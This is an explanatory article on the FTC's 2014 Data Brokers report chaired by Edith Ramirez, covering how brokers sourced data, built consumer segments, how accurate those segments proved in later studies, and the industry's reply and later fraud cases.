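# Edith Ramirez and the 2014 FTC Report on Data Brokers

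## Edith Ramirez, the FTC and the study of nine data brokers

On 27 May 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, published *Data Brokers*, a study of nine data brokers. Data brokers are companies whose main business is to collect personal information from other sources and sell or share it, usually without dealing with the people it describes. The commissioners concluded that the industry's practices suffer from "a fundamental lack of transparency". They asked Congress to consider a law that would let people find out which brokers exist, see the data brokers hold about them, and refuse some of its uses.

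Edith Ramirez chaired the FTC when it released the study, and she made the public case for it. "You may not know them, but data brokers know you," Ramirez (2014) said in her opening remarks on *Data Brokers* on the day of release. The study began under her predecessor, Jon Leibowitz, when the FTC sent its demands to the nine companies in December 2012. Ramirez, a commissioner since 5 April 2010, was one of the five who voted for the demands. She became chair on 4 March 2013 and led the agency until 25 January 2017, according to the FTC's biography of her.

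### The gap in the law

The FTC is mainly an enforcer. Its broadest power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC's (2025) overview of its authority defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency can also write rules against practices it has reason to believe are prevalent, and it can study an industry and recommend legislation.

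Neither test fits data brokers very well. A company that never addresses the public makes few claims that could mislead people, and someone who has never heard of the company will struggle to trace an injury back to it. The FTC has had an easier time when a broker made a promise. For instance, it accused US Search of deception over a "Privacy Lock" service that left customers' names showing in many search results.

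The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) is a stricter law that covers part of the trade. Congress passed it in 1970, when companies were already selling consumer data for credit decisions and few people knew about it. The Act mainly regulates consumer reporting agencies, which compile information for lenders, employers, insurers, landlords and others who decide whether a person is eligible for something. These agencies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and must let people see their reports and dispute mistakes. By 2014 the FTC had brought about 100 cases under the Act and won more than $30 million in penalties.

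Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers a data broker's product depends heavily on how the buyer uses it. The FTC gave the example of John Doe, who applies for a mobile phone contract. If the phone company uses a broker's product to judge whether he will pay his bills, the FCRA probably applies. If the company uses it only to verify his identity, the FCRA may not apply. He can lose the contract either way, but in the second case he may never learn why. The Act also mostly doesn't cover advertising, even when a lender chooses its audience by their finances, except for certain pre-approved credit offers.

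The 2014 study covered three lines of business that fell largely outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act: marketing data, data for verifying identities and detecting fraud, and people-search websites.

Officials had been concerned about this gap for years. An FTC workshop in 1997 prompted the look-up companies to form a self-regulatory group, which the industry shut down in September 2001. In a March 2012 privacy report, the FTC complained that brokers outside the FCRA operated largely out of public view, and it again called for a law giving people access to their data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, then reviewed the statutes. The GAO's *Information Resellers* (2013) concluded that no federal law gave people the right to learn what information companies held about them for marketing, or which companies held it.

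The last of these inquiries was the Senate Commerce Committee's *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), published five months before the FTC's report. The committee's majority staff questioned nine companies that sold marketing data. This group differed from the FTC's nine, though both included Acxiom. Three of the largest companies, Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon, refused to identify their specific sources or their customers.

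### What the FTC asked, and how

The FTC asked for the same two things through compulsory orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the Commission require a company to answer written questions about its business and practices. The company can petition to limit or quash the order. If it doesn't comply, the FTC can sue in federal court, and the company owes a penalty for each day after a thirty-day grace period. The FTC can use these orders for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so an order is not in itself an accusation.

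All nine companies received the same order, dated 14 December 2012. It gave them until 1 February 2013 to file a report that a company official had sworn to. The questions reached back to 1 January 2010 and ran to fine detail. For every product that used personal data, a company had to list:

- the types of data in it, where each type came from and how often it was updated
- any checks on accuracy, with the resulting accuracy rates
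- yearly sales and revenue
- the 25 largest customers of each type, apart from individual consumers
- how it vetted customers, and whether it looked at what they did with the data afterwards

The FTC also asked whether people could see, correct or delete their data or opt out, and how many had tried. The order excluded consumer reports as defined by the FCRA, which some of the nine also sold, so the study does not cover that part of their business.

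FTC staff followed up with more questions and meetings and added material from public sources. The FTC Act protects confidential commercial information, so the FTC reported answers containing it only in aggregate and without company names. For example, the FTC reported that seven of the nine brokers bought data from or sold data to one another, but did not name the seven.

Because of that restriction, the study's most quotable numbers, those the FTC attached to named companies, come from the companies' own websites, brochures and annual reports, where a broker has good reason to make itself sound large. The table below lists these figures. In Acxiom's row, a "segment" is a named category of consumers who share certain traits, or who the broker predicts will share them.

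| Company | Main business | Scale, by the company's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Acxiom | Data and analytics for marketing and fraud detection | 700 million consumers worldwide; over 3,000 segments for nearly every US consumer |
| CoreLogic | Property, consumer and financial data | Over 795 million past property transactions |
| Datalogix | Marketing data | Almost every US household; more than $1 trillion in consumer transactions |
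| eBureau | Scores that predict profitable customers or likely fraud | Over 3 billion new records a month |
| ID Analytics | Identity checks and fraud detection | 1.4 billion consumer transactions |
| Intelius | Background checks and public records | More than 20 billion records |
| PeekYou | Profiles of people drawn from online content | Over 60 social media sites, news sources, homepages and blog platforms |
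| Rapleaf | Personal details matched to email addresses | At least one fact for over 80% of US consumer email addresses |
| Recorded Future | Predictions from historical web data | Over 500,000 open websites |

The Commission chose these firms for variety. It sought large, mid-sized and small brokers, both established and new, and considered how prominent each was, what data it collected and what it sold. The sample was not random, and it is hard to see how anyone could have drawn a random one, since the Senate Commerce Committee staff found no comprehensive list of data brokers, only estimates that ran to many hundreds. "Seven of nine" therefore does not mean 78% of the industry.

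The selection also left out much of the supply chain. The nine got most of their data from other brokers, many of them outside the study, so the FTC often saw a fact being resold but not where it came from. Some of the most sensitive products also came from outside the group. Commissioner Julie Brill noted in a concurring statement that other brokers, not these nine, sold marketing lists of people with addictions or AIDS.

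The industry also changed during the study. In September 2013, after filing its final answers, Acxiom opened a website where people could see and correct some of their marketing data. Rapleaf had become part of LiveRamp, and the FTC treated the two as one company. A buyer took over Rapleaf's assets in October 2013, and two weeks before the report came out, Acxiom announced that it would buy LiveRamp.

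### Three kinds of product

The FTC sorted what the companies sold into three types and added up the revenue for 2012. The total came to about $426.7 million.

| Product type | Companies selling it | Revenue, 2012 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 5 | $196.2 million | 46% |
| Risk mitigation | 4 | $177.8 million | 42% |
| People search | 3 | $52.7 million | 12% |

The company counts add up to twelve because three of the nine brokers sold both marketing and risk mitigation products. The revenue is a small share of the total for what Senate Commerce Committee staff described as a multi-billion dollar industry.

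Marketing products are data, lists or scores that help a client choose whom to advertise to and how. A shop might give a broker its customers' names and addresses and get back their telephone numbers and buying habits, or it might ask for a list of potential customers who fit a description. Some brokers also scored people on how likely they were to respond to an offer, and the FTC warned that a client could use such a score to decide how well to serve someone.

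Risk mitigation products check a customer's identity or flag possible fraud. In one common format, the broker sends the client a score for how risky a transaction is, with codes that explain the score, such as that the Social Security number belongs to a dead person or the address is a prison. Another format is a quiz that asks, for example, which of several email addresses the customer has used. A client can combine the two. In the FTC's example, it might require a high-risk customer to answer five of six questions correctly and a low-risk customer only three. Brokers detect fraud from patterns, such as one Social Security number suddenly appearing at many different addresses. They tend to keep old and even wrong records in these products because an anomaly may reveal a fraudster.

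The John Doe problem was plausible, but the FTC could not say how often risk mitigation products flagged honest people. It had asked every company for accuracy rates, yet reported that it had no information on how common errors were in the data behind these products. The nearest figure came from its earlier study of credit reports, which the FCRA does cover. In that study, 5.2% of consumers had an error on at least one of their three major reports that could make them pay more for things like car loans or insurance. That figure can't be applied to identity checks, which use different data under different rules.

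People search products are websites and services for looking up a named person. A user can enter just a name, phone number or email address and get back the person's relatives, past addresses, court records and social media accounts. Many buyers are private individuals curious about a neighbour or a date. The brokers generally tell users not to rely on the results for decisions about hiring, lending, insurance or housing, which the FCRA covers. The FTC holds that such a disclaimer does not by itself exempt a product from the Act.

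The people search brokers relied mostly on the disclaimer. They did not establish why a customer wanted the information, and they generally did not check afterwards how the customer had used it. Brokers of marketing and risk mitigation products signed contracts that set out forbidden uses, and several screened their clients before a sale. Only a few audited clients, and some of those had cut off clients for breaking the terms.

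The FTC sent no orders for information to the nine brokers' clients, which included banks, insurers, retailers, drug companies, political campaigns and government bodies, and it did not trace how they used the data. It could describe what an insurer might do with a list of people interested in diabetes, but it did not know how many insurers had done so. Much of the later argument about harm centers on that missing evidence.

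### The vote

The Commission approved publication by 4 votes to 0. The fifth member, Terrell McSweeny, who had joined on 28 April 2014, a month before the release, did not take part. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Terrell McSweeny Confirmed as Fifth FTC Commissioner* (2014) that Ramirez and Brill were Democrats, while Maureen Ohlhausen and Joshua Wright were Republicans. Ramirez emphasized this on release day, when she spoke of "our bipartisan Commission". All four agreed that Congress should consider a law to make brokers visible and give people reasonable access to their data, but they differed on what else it should contain. Wright doubted several of the specific proposals, and Brill wanted Congress to go further.

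## How data brokers turned records into consumer segments

The nine data brokers bought information about people, copied it from public records or gathered it from websites, rather than collecting it directly from the people themselves. Most of it came from other brokers. The facts behind a label such as "Soccer Mom" or "Financially Challenged" might have passed through several firms before a company applied it, and the label itself was often an inference.

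### Where the data came from

Six of the nine brokers the FTC studied took data directly from the federal government. The Census Bureau supplied the age, income, education and ethnic make-up of particular city blocks, and the Postal Service supplied changes of address. The Social Security Administration provided a list of people who had died, and federal courts provided bankruptcy records. State and local records added property deeds, hunting licences, voter rolls, driving records and court files. At least 22 states barred the use of voter records for commercial or non-election purposes, and a federal law restricts driving records to uses such as insurance and fraud detection unless the driver consents. The FTC noted that at least one state asked for that consent on the driver's licence application.

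More than half of the brokers also used other public material, such as telephone directories, press reports and social media. Some used programs to copy profiles from sites such as LinkedIn when users had not restricted access and the site allowed copying.

Eight of the nine data brokers bought commercial data. Retailers and catalogue companies supplied records of individual purchases, including the date, amount and type of payment. The goods included toothpaste, expensive shoes and items for people with disabilities. Magazine publishers supplied subscription data, and shopping, news and travel websites supplied lists of their registered users.

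Most of the commercial data came from brokers outside the study. It included the purchase histories of 190 million people, drawn from more than 2,600 merchants. One outside broker held people's answers from surveys, contests and warranty registrations, and had sorted over 240 million people into 1,000 categories of interest.

Because of this resale, a person could hardly trace an item of data to its origin. If a woman fills in a warranty card, the manufacturer may pass her answers to a broker that compiles such cards. That broker may sell them to a second, which may sell them to one of the nine. The last company may then trade them with another of the nine, as seven of them did. To find where a mistake began, she would have to work back through every sale, starting with a company she has probably never heard of. Brokers also used several sources for the same fact (one got contact details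 from twenty), so a broker's record might still be wrong after she corrected one source.

The brokers' contracts with their sources did little to keep consumers informed. Most of the brokers made their sources promise that they had obtained the data legally. Only two required a promise that people had been told about the sharing and given a chance to opt out, and a source could put that notice in its privacy policy. Several brokers also received more data than they wanted because some sources sold only fixed bundles. They might then look for a way to use the extra data, such as in models that predict what people will do.

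### From facts to segments

The FTC distinguished actual data, which a broker obtains from a source, from derived data, which the broker infers. For example, a broker may have actual data showing that someone holds a boating licence and infer from it that she is interested in boating. In another example, a broker infers an interest in technology from a subscription to *Wired* magazine. Both inferences are reasonable, but the licence holder may have given up boating, and the subscription may have been an unwanted gift.

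Brokers sold facts and inferences together. The FTC's appendix of examples has twelve headings and includes the type of roof on a house, purchases of "Novelty Elvis" goods, the presence of an elderly parent, and a household's religion, judged by surname. It does not mark which entries are facts and which are inferences, so a reader can't tell, for example, whether an "Allergy Sufferer" reported an allergy or bought something that suggested one.

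Accurate records can combine into a misleading profile. Two of the brokers stored data as a list of events and assembled a profile only when they searched for someone. In the FTC's example, Jane Doe opens a bank account and gives her address as 123 Main Street. Other entries link that address to a fraudulent transaction and to a dead man who has apparently opened a mobile phone account. A search for Jane Doe returns her bank account and a warning that her address has a history of possible fraud, although no entry connects her with either event.

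From these facts and inferences, brokers built segments in two ways.

One way to create a segment was to write a rule and list everyone in the database who met it. "Soccer Moms", for example, might consist of women aged 21 to 45 who have children and bought sporting goods in the past two years. Such a rule is easy to check, but its accuracy depends on the data, and its conditions only roughly match the segment's name. It would include a mother who bought herself a tennis racket but miss one who drives her daughter to soccer every weekend if she is 46, or if she paid cash for sporting goods and the shop has no record of her.

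The other way was to build a predictive model. To find people who might buy camping gear, a broker could work out which characteristics buyers from the past year shared, search the rest of its database for people with the same characteristics, and label them "Consumers Interested in Buying Camping Gear". The same method could predict who would prefer brand-name medicine or who was likely to seek a chargeback (the reversal of a credit card payment). Because the model relies on resemblance, it can label someone as likely to seek a chargeback even if they have never disputed a bill.

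Brokers sold segments for households and ZIP codes as well as for individuals. This adds another source of error, because a label that fits a neighbourhood on average will be wrong for many of its residents.

### The sensitive segments

Many segments were harmless, such as "Dog Owner" and "Winter Activity Enthusiast". Others concerned ethnicity, income, age or health. Ramirez named several of them in her remarks on the day the FTC released the report. The table gives the FTC's published descriptions.

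| Segment | Who was in it |
|---|---|
| Urban Scramble | A high concentration of low-income Latinos and African Americans |
| Mobile Mixers | The same description as Urban Scramble |
| Rural Everlasting | Single men and women over 66 with "low educational attainment and low net worths" |
| Financially Challenged | People in their prime working years, many of them single parents, with some of the lowest incomes and little wealth |
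| Timeless Traditions | Immigrants, many of retirement age, who have lived in the US for ten years or more, speak some English but generally prefer Spanish, and have below-average incomes |
| Diabetes Interest | No detailed description; the appendix lists purchases or a reported interest related to diabetes |

A broker could have assembled "Urban Scramble", with its "high concentration" of certain racial or ethnic groups, from data on income, housing and location, without selecting people by race or ethnicity. "Diabetes Interest" could include people without diabetes, such as a patient's daughter or someone who buys sugar-free sweets, as well as patients.

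Some descriptions covered people's attitudes as well as their circumstances. People in "Financially Challenged" were described as disliking debt and preferring to buy something now rather than wait. Purchase records don't contain these attitudes; the description applies a generalization about the group to every member. The FTC pointed out that a client could request a list of these people to advertise subprime loans, which are expensive loans for borrowers with poor credit.

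The nine brokers sold health-related labels, including "Allergy Sufferer", "Cholesterol Focus", "Expectant Parent" and "Smoker in Household". Brill noted that the lists of people with addictions or AIDS came from other brokers. For evidence of those lists, the FTC relied on outside sources, including list sellers' web pages and Senate testimony by Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group.

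### From label to advertisement

Clients could have these labels added to their customer records, or they could order lists of people who fit a description. Some products returned a customer's home address from only a name and the shop's ZIP code. A list could also include details such as the ages and household incomes of everyone in a region who was interested in gourmet cooking.

Some of the brokers' marketing scores predicted how likely a person was to respond to an offer. Others flagged addresses where mail tended to go undelivered. Others used blog posts, follower counts and news appearances to measure a person's influence, so that a company could advertise to people who might recommend its products. "We don't really know very much about how these segments are used," Commissioner Julie Brill said in the Los Angeles Times' *FTC calls for curbs on consumer data collection* (2014).

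Three of the nine data brokers offered onboarding, which transfers a person's offline records to the web. The FTC gave the example of a clothing retailer that wants to advertise a new luxury line to people who are not yet its customers.

1. **Segmenting.** The retailer asks for women in ZIP code 12345 who are "Sophisticated Shoppers". The broker searches its database and finds 100,000 people who fit, including Jane Doe.
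2. **Matching.** The broker has bought a list of registered users from a website, Social Media X. It compares that list with the 100,000 and finds that Jane Doe has an account there.
3. **Targeting.** The next time Jane logs in, Social Media X notifies the broker, which places a cookie, a small file, in her browser. The cookie records that she is a woman, lives in 12345 and is a "Sophisticated Shopper". As she moves around the web, sites in the broker's advertising network can show her the retailer's advertisement.

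The brokers told the FTC that the cookie did not contain Jane's name, email or postal address, and that they matched people using code numbers. This hides her identity from the sites that read the cookie, but the label still follows her. The broker could use the same cookie to advertise for any of its other clients until the cookie disappeared from her browser. A lender, for instance, could use onboarding to find its financially distressed customers online and offer them a subprime credit card.

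In 2014, the nine data brokers in the FTC report mainly used offline data to target people online. They did not appear to use people's web browsing to target them offline, although one planned to offer this because its customers had asked for it.

Matching has since come to depend less on cookies. *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes one example, Facebook's arrangement with several large brokers. Facebook converted each user's phone number, email address and other identifiers into codes called hashes and sent them to the brokers. If a broker computed the same hash from its own records, it had found the same person, and it returned the marketing segments it held. Because the segments were linked to the person's account, the match still worked if she changed browsers or cleared her cookies. When the team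 collected its data, over 90% of the US Facebook accounts that advertisers could reach had some broker data attached. Facebook removed the brokers' categories in October 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data.

Advertisers also have reason to rely more on first-party data, which a company gathers from its own customers or visitors. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann and Tucker tested ways of reaching people who decide on IT purchases. First-party demographic data and information about the page where an ad appeared both did better than the segments that brokers sold.

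### How often the labels were right

The brokers had some reason to care about accuracy, since clients could switch to a competitor, but they accepted a good deal of guesswork in marketing products. If a source reported that Jane Doe of 123 Main Street played golf, some brokers would list golf as an interest of a "Jane Dae" at that address. This allowed for misspellings but could also assign one relative's interests to another. When sources disagreed, a broker might use a formula to choose a value. In the FTC's example, two sources give a person's age as 25, one gives 26 and two give a range of 25 to 35, so the broker records 25.

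The brokers' contracts promised clients little about accuracy. Some brokers stated that their information was only as accurate as their sources and accepted no duty to check it. Others avoided the subject and promoted their products as useful and predictive. The FTC published no measured error rate for the segments, so evidence of their accuracy comes from later studies.

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers. In their first test, a charity advertising campaign in Australia in early 2016, six ad-buying platforms had to reach men aged 25 to 54 and could choose their own data and websites. On average, 59% of the advertisements reached men in that group, compared with 26.5% expected from random delivery.

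Some of that success could have come from the platforms' skill in choosing websites, so the team then tested the brokers' labels alone. They took cookies belonging to members of a survey panel, whose age, sex and interests they knew, and checked how the brokers had labeled each cookie.

| Label | People with the label who fit it | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Male, 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
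| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | about 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | about 18% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

The top row compares brokers with chance only loosely, so it doesn't establish that they did worse. In most cases the available label covered men aged 25 to 44, a smaller group than the one behind the 26.5%. The interest labels look much better, partly because they were easy to satisfy. Anyone who wished to travel at least once counted as interested in travel. Shared computers explain some of the errors. Brokers identified men correctly 51.4% of the time in households without children, but only 37.2% in households with them.

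The age figures help explain why clients put up with so many mistakes. About two thirds of the people labelled 35 to 44 were not that age, but an advertiser who used the label would reach the right group nearly twice as often as one who picked people at random. However, Neumann and colleagues concluded that the segments often cost more than they were worth, except where the advertising space itself was expensive.

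Their test used profiles built from web browsing, whereas most of the data in the FTC's study came from offline records. Venkatadri and colleagues tested data closer to those records. They ran a separate Facebook advertisement for each of 507 broker labels available in the US and aimed them at volunteers who had installed a browser extension. Facebook showed each advertisement only to people with the matching label, so the advertisements detected by the extension revealed which labels each volunteer had. In all, 183 volunteers rated the accuracy of 1,432 labels.

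Volunteers rated 40.6% of the labels "completely accurate", 40.5% "not at all accurate", and the rest in between. Two of the brokers, Acxiom and Datalogix, had been among the FTC's nine. Volunteers rated 27.4% of Acxiom's labels "not at all accurate", though on only 95 ratings, and 42.0% of those from Datalogix, which Oracle had since bought. Labels about purchases were relatively accurate, with 26.1% rated "not at all accurate", compared with 47.2% for income and wealth and 60.7% for cars. The brokers had labeled one unemployed student a top-level executive. Old data was only part of the problem, since volunteers thought that just 24% of the imperfect labels had fitted them better in the past.

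The volunteers judged accuracy themselves and were younger than the general population. Some errors may have arisen when Facebook matched accounts to broker records. Still, the same people rated Facebook's own labels more favorably, calling 25.3% "not at all accurate". In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), users rated 48.8% of the inferences an AI prototype drew from their phone data as completely accurate. That is somewhat above the brokers' 40.6%, but the people and the kinds of inference were different.

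Other recent studies found similar faults but did not measure how common they are. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher used California's privacy law to request personal data from brokers. Four companies returned vague inferences, with several age ranges or contradictory interests, and the researcher also received a stranger's personal details. For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers bought records that companies had compiled from online forms. One company, QuoteWizard, listed a height and weight for each person, although its form did not ask for them. It may have bought the figures from another broker or filled in placeholders.

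Errors are more common for some groups than for others. For *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (2022), Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński chose 35,720 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people and the same spread of ages in each group. They sent the names and addresses to Experian, a large broker outside the FTC's nine, and paid it to add each person's age. They checked the results against the voter rolls, allowing a year's difference. Experian returned the right age for 64% of white voters, 59% of Black voters, 55% of Asian voters and 51% of Hispanic voters. Some of the failures were people it could not find. Among those it did find, it was right for about 79% of white voters and 69% of Hispanic voters. A segment that depends on age, income and family together has more chances to be wrong than age alone.

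The pattern extends beyond one company and one state. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker found that brokers were more likely to have accurate profiles of people who were richer, better educated and owned their homes. The research drew on five field tests and 15 brokers, according to a summary by their collaborator Sapiezynski (2024). People with lower incomes were also less likely to have a profile. If the same was true of the brokers in the FTC's study, segments such as "Urban Scramble" and "Financially Challenged" covered the people whose data was most likely to be wrong.

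## The harms Ramirez warned of and the industry's reply

Ramirez worried about accurate labels as well as mistaken ones, because an accurate label can also hurt someone, depending on who buys it and why. But in the opening remarks that the FTC published on 27 May 2014, she granted that data brokers help prevent fraud, improve products and show people advertisements that suit them. She said the law she wanted would leave brokers free to go on doing so. The FTC's report added that brokers' data lets small businesses reach customers they would otherwise miss, which increases competition.

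### Her three concerns

Ramirez's first concern was the breadth and complexity of the trade. Brokers held billions of data points on nearly every US consumer and resold them so often that anyone tracing a fact to its source faced "a complex maze of companies". They had also begun to use people's offline purchases to find them online.

Her second concern was that brokers sorted people by race and ethnicity, income, age, health, religion and political leanings. Her third was what clients might do with the results, which she mostly raised as open questions. She asked whether some people would lose the chance to buy the same goods at the same prices as their neighbours, whether some would see only advertisements for subprime loans while others saw advertisements for credit cards, and whether companies would routinely give some people worse customer service.

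Nine months earlier, at a conference in Aspen, Colorado, Ramirez (2013) had warned in *The Privacy Challenges of Big Data* of a similar danger she called "data determinism", in which companies might judge people by inferences and correlations instead of by anything they had done. She argued that a company may tolerate one error in ten or in a hundred, but to the person it misjudges the result "may feel like arbitrariness-by-algorithm". She accepted that human decisions are also imperfect, and asked for oversight and a way to correct mistakes.

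### One label, two uses

The same data broker label can help or harm a person, depending on who buys it. A company can use "Diabetes Interest" to send someone coupons for sugar-free products, while an insurer could use it to classify the same person as a higher risk. A motorcycle dealer could send discounts to "Biker Enthusiasts", while an insurer could infer that they behave dangerously. "Smoker in Household" could help a company sell air filters, but a lender, employer or university could hold it against an applicant. A person who saw one of these labels in a broker's file would not know how it would be used, and so could not tell whether to object.

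The insurer in these examples would be guessing both that the label is right and that it predicts costly claims.

The law might not stop the insurer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives people rights over data used to decide on insurance, but the FTC noted that those rights are not triggered when a client refuses someone insurance based on marketing data from a broker that does not meet the Act's definition of a consumer reporting agency. A broker that sells a list for advertising and forbids other uses may therefore fall outside the Act even when a client ignores the contract. The brokers sold marketing products to insurers, but the FTC cited no insurer that had used a segment in this way.

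### The identity check

In her other example, Ramirez said a mobile phone company might refuse her a contract because a broker's product suggested that she was an identity thief. As with John Doe, the FCRA might not require anyone to tell her why.

A fraud detection product may flag an application because its records link the applicant's Social Security number to somebody else. A careless match might confuse John Doe, Senior, with John Doe, Junior, who lives in the same house. The brokers that checked identities tried to avoid this by matching several details, such as a driving licence as well as a name. But if a mistake got through, the customer couldn't stop it from happening again at the next company, because he wouldn't know that a broker was involved. Even finding the broker might not help, because only two of the four that sold these products let people see their data in some form,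 and only one let them correct it. The others thought corrections would help fraudsters.

Stuart Pratt, president of the credit bureaus' trade association, rejected the premise, saying that its members' products are "used to inform a transaction, not stop it" (Pfeifle, *Industry Reaction to FTC Data Brokers Report*, 2014). Pratt described a warning as a "yellow flag" that prompts a bank to ask the customer for more proof. This might irritate people, but he saw no harm in it.

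The FTC's description of the products partly supports Pratt, since a client could respond to a high risk score by requiring the customer to answer more quiz questions correctly. But the client decides what to do with a flag, and Pratt spoke for the companies selling the products. Commissioner Julie Brill wrote in her concurring statement that a business might demand extra steps, charge more or block the transaction. An honest customer could also fail a quiz drawn from faulty records.

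Brill was more troubled by scores that describe a group. An "aggregated" credit score averages the scores of five to 15 households in a small postal area. People who pay every bill on time can still get a poor score because of their neighbours, and they can do little to change it.

### "No actual harm"

Peggy Hudson replied for the Direct Marketing Association (DMA), a trade group that represented data brokers. She said that after two years and thousands of pages of documents, the FTC had found "no actual harm to consumers" and could only point to possible misuses "that do not occur". AdExchanger's *FTC To Congress* (2014) also reported the DMA's legal argument that marketing data "is used exclusively for marketing purposes" and that federal law already regulates data that influences decisions about eligibility. The DMA cited the FCRA and two other laws, one on health information and one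 on financial institutions.

Hudson also thought the industry could police itself. "Self-regulation is working," she told Lohr (2014), in *New Curbs Sought on the Personal Data Industry*. The DMA said it had enforced ethical standards for more than 40 years, and it ran a website where people could opt out of advertising mail.

This was a serious argument, because the brokers had given sworn answers to detailed questions. If clients were widely using segments to refuse people insurance or jobs, some evidence of it might have turned up. According to Lohr, Ramirez herself told reporters that the study "did not identify any unlawful activity".

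Acxiom was the largest of the nine companies, by Lohr's account. Its chief privacy officer, Jennifer Barrett Glasgow, told Pfeifle that Acxiom generally agreed with the FTC's observations. She said that most of the practices the FTC wanted had been in the company's and the industry's codes of conduct for years, and that the report "essentially calls for them to be embodied in law". As proof of Acxiom's commitment, she cited AboutTheData, the data-access site it had opened in 2013. If she was right, a law would have required little change at Acxiom and would mainly have constrained competitors that did less.

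Commissioner Joshua Wright also asked for evidence of harm, in footnotes to the report he had voted to publish. He called the FTC's proposal on identity checks premature because nobody had shown that this "hypothetical problem" existed or how extensive it was. The FTC had no error rates for these products with which to answer him. On discrimination, Wright thought the agency should use its existing enforcement powers against anyone who broke the law. He wanted evidence of whether clients were misusing the data, and how much, before Congress or the FTC made brokers investigate them.

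### What the missing evidence proves

Hudson's claim that the misuses "do not occur" also went beyond the evidence, which would look much the same whether misuse was rare or common. The FTC had questioned data sellers but not buyers, and only a few of the sellers audited their clients. Complaints would not necessarily reveal misuse either, because someone who gets a worse offer rarely learns that being placed in a segment was the reason.

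Wright's demand for evidence was reasonable but hard to meet without some of the disclosure the FTC was asking Congress to require. The agency could have gathered some of this evidence itself by ordering some of the brokers' clients, such as retailers, to provide information.

The study concerned products that the law mostly did not reach, so the finding that nobody had broken the law doesn't settle the matter either. Brill told Pfeifle that some of the practices troubled her but were not necessarily unfair or deceptive. She wrote in her statement that nothing in the report suggested that brokers or clients were breaking anti-discrimination laws, but she thought misuse was foreseeable. Some segments closely follow traits such as ethnicity, and some of those laws apply only in settings such as lending, not in marketing or fraud detection.

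The FTC can sometimes act before an injury occurs. *Getting to Know You, Getting to Know All About You* (2014), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that the agency's power over unfair practices extends to those "likely to cause" substantial injury. But for most of Ramirez's examples, the FTC's study had shown only that harm was possible, not that it was likely.

The FTC could cite a failed attempt at self-regulation. In 1997, look-up companies formed the Individual Reference Services Group, which had principles for screening clients, partly to prevent misuse. The FTC commended the effort at the time but thought it did too little to make the companies' practices visible. The industry closed the group after about four years. A series of data breaches followed, several at the broker ChoicePoint. In 2006 the FTC accused ChoicePoint of failing to check who its subscribers were,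 which had let some of them use people's data illegally.

That history concerns look-up services, so it does not prove that the DMA's much older code for marketers had failed. Four of the five marketing brokers in the study let people opt out, as one would expect if the code worked. However, they typically explained this in long privacy policies on their own websites, and most people had never heard of these companies. The industry could also abandon a voluntary code, as it had in 2001, and firms outside a trade group had no duty to follow one. Brill said there were "more aggressive players out there" than Acxiom and the DMA's members.

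### Harm in later cases

Clear evidence of harm came within seven months of the report, though it did not involve insurers or phone companies. In December 2014 the FTC sued LeapLab, a broker that bought applications for payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Each application contained a Social Security number and bank account details. According to the complaint, LeapLab sold about 5% of the applications to online lenders for $10 to $150 each, and the other 95% for about 50 cents each to buyers with no legitimate need for them.

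One of LeapLab's buyers was Ideal Financial Solutions, which allegedly took millions of dollars from people's accounts for products they had never bought. Ideal acquired data on at least 2.2 million people from various brokers, and LeapLab supplied the account details of at least 16% of them (about 350,000). LeapLab hired one of Ideal's executives as its chief marketing officer and allegedly kept selling to Ideal despite knowing what Ideal was doing. PYMNTS's *FTC/Data Broker Settle Over Selling Scammers’ Bank Account Data* (2016) reported that a federal court later ordered the defendants to stop selling sensitive personal data. In August 2015 the FTC brought a similar case against another broker, whose data Ideal allegedly used to take at least $7.1 million.

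The LeapLab case disproves any general claim that selling personal data harms nobody, but it provides little evidence about segments. The harm came from raw bank details, and better screening would not have prevented it, because the seller already knew its client was a fraud. None of the nine firms was a defendant. The case also gave Wright some support, because all five commissioners, including him, voted to bring it under the existing law on unfair practices.

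Epsilon's case is much closer to what the FTC had studied. Epsilon, one of the largest marketing companies in the world, was not among the nine companies in the FTC's report, but it was one of three that had refused to identify their customers to the Senate Commerce Committee. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

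Epsilon used predictive models to find the people most likely to respond to a client's mailings. It admitted that from July 2008 to July 2017 employees in one unit knowingly sold lists of such people to fraudsters. The fraudsters' letters told people they had won a large prize, or offered them a personal psychic service, in return for a fee. Those who paid, many of them elderly, got nothing of value. Some of the data came from Epsilon's legitimate clients, including charities. The unit sold data on more than 30 million people and kept selling after it learned some of its clients had been arrested or convicted.

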